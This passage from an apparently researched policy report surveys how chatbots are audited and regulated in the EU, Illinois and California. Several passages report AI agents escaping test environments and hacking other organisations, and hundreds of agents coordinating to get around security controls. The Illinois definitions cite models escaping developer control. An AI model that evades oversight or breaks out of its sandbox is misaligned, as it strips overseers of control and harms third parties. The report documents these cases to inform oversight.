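In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same study, reports that none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026 the security company HackerOne published a standard promise for its customers to adopt. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if others pursue claims against them. The promise covers only systems the adopter owns or controls, so a hospital could authorise tests of its own chatbot, but the company that supplies the underlying model might still object.

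Companies already give chosen researchers access through their own programmes, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute because the company can favour people it knows or agrees with. A company that knows which accounts belong to testers could also treat them differently. Brundage and colleagues point out that this would spoil a test of how well the company detects abuse across its whole service. A university could instead keep the list of approved accounts and tell the company only when the company is about to suspend one, which would deal with both problems.

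Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours with conditions, and warn against wording that would leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable when something goes wrong. A promise not to sue also does not give anyone a right to internal data. That right would require a law, such as the EU's rules on researchers' access to data from very large online platforms.

### Security, secrets and users' privacy

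Companies worry that an auditor could leak a model's weights or the methods behind it. Anyone with the leaked weights could run the model without the company's filters, so the public also has an interest in preventing such leaks.

An auditor can do most of the work without taking a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which the auditor sends programs to the company's servers and receives only the results. The auditor could first develop the tests on a mock model with mock data. Some combinations of results might still allow someone to reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to challenge requests, and a third party has to settle any disputes.

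For more sensitive work, auditors could use a secure room at the company, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and penalties would apply, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since rival companies regularly recruit them. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse auditors access altogether, though it is a good reason to control how they work.

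An auditor's test questions also need protection from the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's outside evaluators use a setting that prevents the company from storing their tests. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. They also describe a trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute of sealed-off computing environments that protect both the auditor's and the company's secrets, though so far only with small systems that the public does not use.

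Users' privacy is the hardest of these concerns to address, because the logs that would show how a chatbot treats people also contain what those people told it. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. But Anthropic's summarising tool, Clio, sometimes leaves names in its summaries, so summaries alone are not safe. As with training data, an auditor could instead take away only counts, leaving out any count so small that it might identify someone. A hospital could also ask patients for permission to include their conversations, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

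## What does European law require?

Three European laws apply to chatbots. The AI Act binds companies that develop models and those that sell or use AI for sensitive tasks such as hiring. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on very large online services, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anyone who handles personal data. Only the DSA requires a yearly independent audit, and ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot subject to that requirement.

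| Law | Bias | Misinformation | Privacy | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: model providers | Only if the company finds a large-scale risk | Mainly deliberate manipulation | Only if the company finds a large-scale risk | Outside evaluators for the most capable models, under a voluntary code |
| AI Act: high-risk uses | Yes, in uses such as hiring, from December 2027 | Little | Little | Not for hiring tools |
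| DSA | Yes, as a risk to fundamental rights | Yes, especially about elections and health | Yes, as a risk to fundamental rights | Independent audit every year |
| GDPR | Some automated decisions | False statements about identifiable people | Yes | No regular audit, but authorities can carry one out |

### What model providers must do

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The documentation, which regulators can request, must describe any methods the provider used to detect bias in its training data, but the provider does not have to show that the finished model treats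 people equally.

The Act presumes that the most capable models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, pose systemic risk, so it places extra duties on their providers. Providers must test these models, including with hostile prompts, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so large-scale discrimination or false information could qualify.

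A voluntary code of practice from 2025 supplies most of the detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company that doesn't sign has to meet the same duties another way. Under the safety chapter, the provider of a systemic-risk model must always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination and privacy appear only in a longer list of examples to consider when looking for further risks. A company could therefore consider bias, decide that it is not a systemic risk, and do no more about it under the code.

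Under the code, these companies should also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code also assigns four responsibilities within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which means checking that the rest works.

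### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The office can also order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

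The Act lets the AI Office appoint independent experts for an evaluation and demand access to a model's source code. That could give an examiner the deep access that Casper and colleagues consider necessary. But the office can use this power only when a company's documents don't show clearly whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, so it is not a form of regular auditing.

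The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

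In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, though the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

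The new regulator understandably started with these serious incidents, but no request so far has been reported to cover biased decisions, wrong answers or leaked personal details. The office also has little capacity to take on more. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, about one for each company that received a request in August. An open letter described by Uuk complains that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including evaluation results.

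### High-risk uses such as hiring

A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI, whichever model is involved. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The provider of a hiring tool will have to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. It must also keep records, allow for human oversight and make sure the tool is suitably accurate. The Act sets no threshold like the four-fifths rule, so the provider has to decide how large a gap between groups is too large, with help from technical standards where they exist.

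These rules were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. The amendments came into force six days before that date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules will now apply to hiring and other stand-alone uses from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not be expected to comply before the technical standards were ready.

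The delay also lets more systems qualify for an existing exemption. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly, although public authorities face a final deadline. Vendors therefore have another sixteen months to launch hiring tools under the old conditions. The exemption will matter less if replacing the language model inside a tool counts as a significant change, because most tools will then lose it quickly.

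Few high-risk systems will need an outside assessor. Providers of hiring, education and credit-scoring systems check their own compliance, document the result and declare that the system conforms. For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the provider needs an assessment by an approved outside body unless it has fully applied recognised standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing approval procedure. The hospital chatbot from the earlier example would probably count as a medical device, since it advises patients how soon to come in, and European law requires an outside body to assess most software of that kind.

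Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and notify the authority that supervises the market. The Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment until January 15, 2027, as Uuk reports, and the duty begins in December 2027. It applies mainly to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and lenders and insurers. It usually does not apply to a private firm filling an ordinary vacancy.

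### Using sensitive data to find bias

The GDPR prohibits companies from using data on people's ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This limits auditors who want to calculate an impact ratio by ethnic group. Sex and age are not in this restricted category, so European companies can compare men with women more easily than they can compare ethnic groups.

The AI Act of 2024 makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 omnibus extended the legal basis for using sensitive data in this way, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This matters for language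 models because most are not high-risk systems in themselves.

The original exception also bars the provider from passing the data to other parties. This protects applicants but makes it hard for an independent auditor to recalculate a company's figures from individual records. As with training data, the auditor could take away only totals. A paired test avoids this problem because it uses invented applicants.

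### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Bing. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

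Reports disagree about when the new duties begin. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land gives the end of December. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November, which must be a mistake, since it is only three months after the designation. ChatGPT therefore has no audit duty yet.

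The duties follow a yearly cycle that begins with a risk assessment. OpenAI must examine how its service could spread illegal content or harm minors, people's wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections or public security. Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so on paper the assessment covers all three harms raised in the calls for audits. To assess the risk to elections, OpenAI could ask ChatGPT about voting rules in every EU language and count the wrong and outdated answers. OpenAI must also assess these risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

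OpenAI then has to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it found. If ChatGPT gave out old registration deadlines, the company could make it search official election sites before answering. OpenAI would need to repeat the questions afterwards to know whether this had helped.

OpenAI must then undergo an independent audit, for which it will choose and pay the auditor. Under the DSA, the fee can't depend on the findings, the auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous year, and no firm can audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. OpenAI must give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is wholly positive, OpenAI has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why not.

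This comes closer to a true audit than anything in the AI Act, but the standard is vague. The auditor judges whether OpenAI assessed its risks diligently and responded effectively, and the DSA sets no maximum share of wrong answers. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the company had done enough if its error rate on voting questions were 12%. An auditor who knows more about compliance than about language models could also accept a weak test of bias.

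The auditor has a year from the start of the duties to complete the first audit of ChatGPT, which makes it due around the beginning of 2028. OpenAI then has up to three months to publish the report, with confidential parts removed.

Outside researchers may learn something earlier. The DSA lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's measures work. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The right to public data seems less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. Vetted access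 could fill that gap but may be slow. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the DSA, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. That is twice the AI Act's maximum for model providers. A fine may take time, though. The shopping site Temu received one for a poor risk assessment two years after its designation.

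### Is ordinary chat covered?

Many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. If someone asks when an election takes place and the model answers from memory, it isn't obvious that a law on search engines applies.

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. The designation does not appear to separate the product's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messaging. If the same distinction applied to ChatGPT, ordinary chat could fall outside the duties. But the DSA also requires a company to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as one. Even if chat does not qualify, they think the assessment of search would have to consider how the underlying model selects and presents information.

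The broader reading is more convincing. Snapchat's messages come from other users, whereas ChatGPT writes all its answers, with or without a search, and often determines automatically whether to search. An auditor who tested only the answers that used a search would miss those where the model should have searched but didn't, which are probably more likely to be outdated. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question.

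Other chatbots could follow. The law firm Burges Salmon expects companies behind any assistant with live web search to study the decision closely. Chatbots with fewer than 45 million users still won't have to be audited, however badly they perform, and neither will most tools that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

### When does data protection law apply to a model?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a trained model counted as anonymous, a company could store and share it without following the GDPR, although it would still have to protect what users typed. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed whether a model can count as anonymous in Opinion 28/2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had requested the opinion, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR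 Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous because it contains only numbers. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through questions, whether on purpose or by accident. The company has to consider every method that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities can ask for evidence such as the results of extraction and membership inference tests.

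This standard is demanding because extraction tests alone can't prove that a company meets it. Researchers have recovered so much text from commercial models that a large model trained on unfiltered web pages seems very unlikely to meet it. A company could make a much better case for a model trained with strong differential privacy.

The board also said that a company may train on personal data without people's consent if it has a "legitimate interest" and meets three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The company must need the personal data and have no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

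Text published online is not automatically free to use. At the third step, an authority asks whether people could reasonably expect their words to train a model, given where they posted them, what the site's privacy settings were and whether they knew the information was public. The authority could therefore reach different conclusions about a politician's speech and a patient's forum post, even if both are public. The post would also be harder to use because the GDPR restricts health data more tightly. A company can strengthen its case by leaving out sensitive sites or by letting people object before training starts.

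Deployers, such as a hospital that licenses a model, should also make an appropriate assessment of whether the provider developed it lawfully. The public summaries of training content are too vague to help much with this.

The AI omnibus of July 2026 did not change these tests. In November 2025, the Commission had also proposed a wider package that would amend the GDPR to say that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. That package was still unsettled in June 2026, when ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) appeared.

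### Italy's fine and what became of it

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to enforce the GDPR against a chatbot before the board had given its opinion. In 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante found the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with users. The Garante also objected to the lack of age checks and OpenAI's failure to notify it of a March 2023 data breach. It ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

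The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026 without ruling on any of these findings. Under the GDPR, the lead authority for cross-border cases is that of the country where a company has its main European establishment. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier violations, but the court held that the file should have gone to Ireland as soon as the subsidiary was recognised. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the open questions.

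*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article by legal scholars, disputes this reasoning and warns of a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT was launched. It also suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide the point. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had published a final decision about that period by March 2026, although several had opened investigations in 2023.

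The unresolved cases include complaints about false statements that models made about people. A security researcher complained in Poland about invented details of his life, and noyb, the group behind the Norwegian complaint about a false murder story, filed another in Austria in April 2024. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. A company can block an answer or add web search fairly easily, but it can't reliably edit a single fact in a model's weights, and no authority has yet decided whether blocking is enough to satisfy that right.

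Fines are a poor measure of the GDPR's effect, however. Within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training. Pressure from the Irish regulator led Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train its chatbot Grok. These authorities changed what companies did with personal data without auditing a model. They did less to establish what the law requires, since a settlement produces no ruling that later cases can rely on.

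### One chatbot, three harms

Suppose a chatbot has the same legal position as ChatGPT, with a designated search function and a European headquarters in Dublin. In one week it advises a Spanish recruiter to choose men over equally qualified women for interviews, tells a voter the wrong election date, and gives a stranger a private person's home address.

In the first case, the easiest party to take action against is the recruiter's employer. European equality law already prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment. A rejected woman could go to a Spanish court or seek help from the country's equality body, but she would first have to find out that the recruiter had used a chatbot.

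The AI Act might help from December 2027, but a general chatbot is not necessarily a high-risk system, because its provider did not design it for hiring. An employer that turns it into a tool for selecting candidates can take on the provider's duties. The Commission has published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Spain's market surveillance authority would normally enforce the rules, although the omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role. If the chatbot had instead told a woman to ask for a lower salary than a man, no employer would have made a decision, and the high-risk rules would hardly apply. The main legal route would then be the DSA's assessment of risks to fundamental rights, if it covers ordinary chat.

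If a model gave the wrong election date, the Commission could act under the DSA together with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. It would have to show that the company had failed to assess or reduce a risk to elections. That would require testing the model on many questions, since a single wrong answer would not break the law. These duties do not apply until January 2027. A voter who missed the election could complain to the regulator in their own country, but a fine two years later would not restore the vote. An election office that noticed the error could help more people by reporting it to the company the same day.

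The woman whose address appeared has the clearest personal rights. She can ask the company to erase it, and she can complain to her own country's data protection authority, which would pass the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission as lead authority. The investigator should first repeat the question with web search switched off. If the address disappears, the chatbot probably found it on a website, and the company can exclude that page from its results. If the address still appears, the model may have memorised it. The company would then have to filter the address out of the answer, try to make the model unlearn it, or retrain the model. The company would also find it very hard to claim that the model is anonymous.

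## What do laws in the United States and China require?

From 2028, independent auditors will check whether the largest AI developers follow Illinois's rules on preventing catastrophes. In China, a company must test a chatbot's training text and answers against numerical limits before offering it to the public. The Chinese tests cover parts of all three harms, along with political speech that the government forbids. The Illinois audit covers none of the three harms, so Americans who suffer discrimination, false answers or leaks of personal data must rely mainly on other laws.

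### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that neither requires an audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit only of a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, such a company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces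 the risk and protects the model's weights from theft, and who inside the company is responsible. The company writes the framework and sets its thresholds.

The company must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Suppose the company promises in its framework to test each new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to have a senior executive review the results before release. The auditor could ask for the test records, check that the executive reviewed them in time, and report any model released without that review. The act does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether the company's threshold was strict enough.

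In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley expects AI audits to verify that safeguards work, as well as that procedures exist. The act's audit requirements are narrower: the auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Testing the safeguards is a separate task, and the company's framework must describe how it uses outsiders to do it.

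The auditor has a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. This improves on the voluntary access that most outside evaluators depend on. The company can still require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the act lacks the European rules that bar firms that recently sold a company related services from auditing it, and that limit an auditor to ten years with the same company. An Illinois auditor could therefore keep one large client indefinitely and would have a financial reason not to upset it.

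Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed where it safely can. The published copy will include the auditor's methods and the names of the people involved, unless the company can justify removing them.

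The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and breaking the company's own framework. Individuals can't sue under the act. A company that fails to file a separate disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts also faces penalties of $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

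These penalties are small for the companies involved. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a moderately thorough safety audit would cost $1 million or more, so a first fine might cost less than the audit. Most companies will probably comply anyway, because customers and investors would notice a missing report.

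### Why bias, false answers and leaks fall outside the audit

The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the act defines by both the size of the harm and its cause. A model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
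- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A hiring model that rejected 10,500 more Black applicants than it would have under equal treatment would meet neither part of this definition. A chatbot that gave a million voters the wrong election date or revealed a million home addresses would not meet it either.

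False medical advice comes closest. Suppose a chatbot told thousands of patients to double a dose, and 60 of them died over several months. That would be enough deaths, but they would probably not count as a single incident, and bad advice is not one of the three listed causes. An auditor could still find that the developer fully complied with the act that year.

Lawmakers chose this focus deliberately. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as narrowly concerned with the most severe harms. There are good reasons to audit for those harms, but an employer or a hospital could wrongly take a developer's success in an independent audit as evidence that its model is fair or accurate.

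The act requires one document that could help someone auditing a model for ordinary harms. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must publish the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. An auditor of the hospital chatbot could check whether the developer allows medical triage, or whether it claims to support the patients' languages. The act does not require the developer to publish error rates for those languages or uses.

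Illinois cities can't fill the gap by regulating frontier models, because the act reserves that power to the state. They could perhaps still regulate employers who use such models, as New York City does with its bias-audit law.

### Does the threshold catch the right models?

The figure of 10²⁶ calculations was meant to pick out the most capable models. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer calculations than that. Better training methods had let it get more capability from each calculation.

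Illinois also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, but this doesn't solve the problem. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes post-training too. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

A company needs only one model above the threshold to become a frontier developer, so Anthropic may have to undergo the audit even if most of its models are below it. However, the framework and the release reports apply only to frontier models, so the auditor would have no duty to examine the others. If a company's cheaper models handle most of its conversations, the audit could leave out the models that most people use.

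Accident reporting has the same gap. Illinois encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of AI agents in that incident had coordinated to get around security controls and broken into another organisation's systems.

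A fixed threshold can miss capable models as training methods improve. If a certain level of ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to reach, and a new training method makes each calculation four times as effective, the next company can reach the same level with 7.5 × 10²⁵. That total falls below the threshold, so the act does not require the company to assess its model.

Researchers used to worry more about the opposite error, that a threshold would cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research institute, projected that growth in computing would push many models over any fixed threshold, so regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, recommended updating such thresholds and combining them with other measures, though it accepted that more computing had so far tended to bring more capability. Both errors can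 occur together, since a developer that uses computing inefficiently can cross the threshold with a mediocre model while a more efficient developer stays below it with a better model.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect his own company more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. The EU already uses 10²⁵ to presume that a model poses systemic risk. Kaplan would also judge models by what they can do after training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from his data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A measure taken before post-training would have missed this difference.

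Computing power and ability are not good criteria for choosing whom to audit for bias, misinformation and privacy. GPT-3.5-turbo was far less capable than today's models, yet it was the only one of the fourteen in Gao and colleagues' hiring test that favoured White names. An old, cheap model that screens a million applicants can do more damage than an advanced one that screens a hundred. The number of people affected would be a better criterion, and the EU's Digital Services Act already uses a similar one.

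### California's voluntary auditors

California took a different approach in September 2026, with two laws about who may do audits. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the first, SB 813, on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It sets up "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems and models, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and will convene working groups to identify safety standards.

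The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) treats the two laws as one framework, in which SB 813 covers the organisations that verify systems and AB 1405 covers the registry. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports that the governor's office called them the country's first standards for independent AI audits.

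These laws could be more useful against the three harms than the Illinois audit. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, a covered audit either checks whether a system complies with applicable state law or assesses it against an advanced safety standard. CIO Dive also describes the signed law as covering compliance with state law. That includes California's rules on discrimination and privacy, so a verification organisation might audit a hiring tool for bias or a chatbot for leaks of personal data.

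A company with a bad product can avoid a voluntary audit by not asking for one. Unless customers insist on audits, a voluntary scheme is likely to attract companies that expect to do well. A hospital could require an audit in its contract with a chatbot's provider and specify the languages and groups to test, but a patient using a free chatbot can't set such terms.

On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers proposed a much stronger law, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement Act (AB 1), which would place evaluators inside large AI developers. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. According to Newsweek, the state would assign the evaluators. This would remove one conflict of interest that Illinois leaves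 in place. California's emergency services office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that the bill would also lower the threshold to 10²⁵. It would add recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI, to the list of catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz supports the bill and hopes it will pass in a similar form. But the bill still focuses on catastrophic risks. An evaluator who worked inside a company every day might notice a test showing that its chatbot treats dialects unequally, but the evaluator's job would be to look for catastrophic risks.

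A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between research, safety work and customers, with independent verification. Two other bills deal more directly with privacy. AB 11 would ban the sale or sharing of sensitive personal information, such as health data and precise location, and AB 25 would limit the use of workers' personal information to train AI that could replace them. All of these are proposals, and the legislature starts work on them in January 2027.

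### Washington's opposition

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its act even though the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to identify laws they considered burdensome and to use some federal funding as leverage. In the order, he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results.

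An executive order can't cancel a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. A newer bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek reported on it in December 2026. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White describes states as filling a gap left by a Congress that can't agree.

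If Congress passed that draft, the Illinois audit requirement and California's AB 1 would be most at risk, because they regulate developers. Ordinary discrimination law would probably survive, since it applies to employers whether or not they use AI. If Congress instead left the Illinois law in place, a developer could comply with it by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also required independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the California and New York laws lack this condition.

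### Which American laws do reach the three harms?

Discrimination law is the strongest of them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and been rejected every time. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

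If this theory holds, a supplier of hiring software could be liable even if it has not trained a large model and no frontier law covers it, and deployers might no longer bear the risk alone. A lawsuit can also give access to records that auditors seldom see. Mobley's lawyers can ask the court to make Workday hand over data about real applicants and decisions, which they could use to calculate selection rates by age. But lawsuits take years, and this one started only because one applicant suspected the software.

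Since January 2026, Illinois employers may not use AI in employment decisions such as hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating, and they must tell workers and applicants when they use it for these decisions. California's employment regulations treat an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination claim. Neither state requires regular independent audits of these tools, though the California rule gives employers a good reason to pay for one.

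Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' impact every year. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties had begun. The new law is due to start in January 2027 and relies on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review. These rights help people who have already been rejected, but they are less likely to uncover a gap of two percentage points between groups, because no single applicant can see it.

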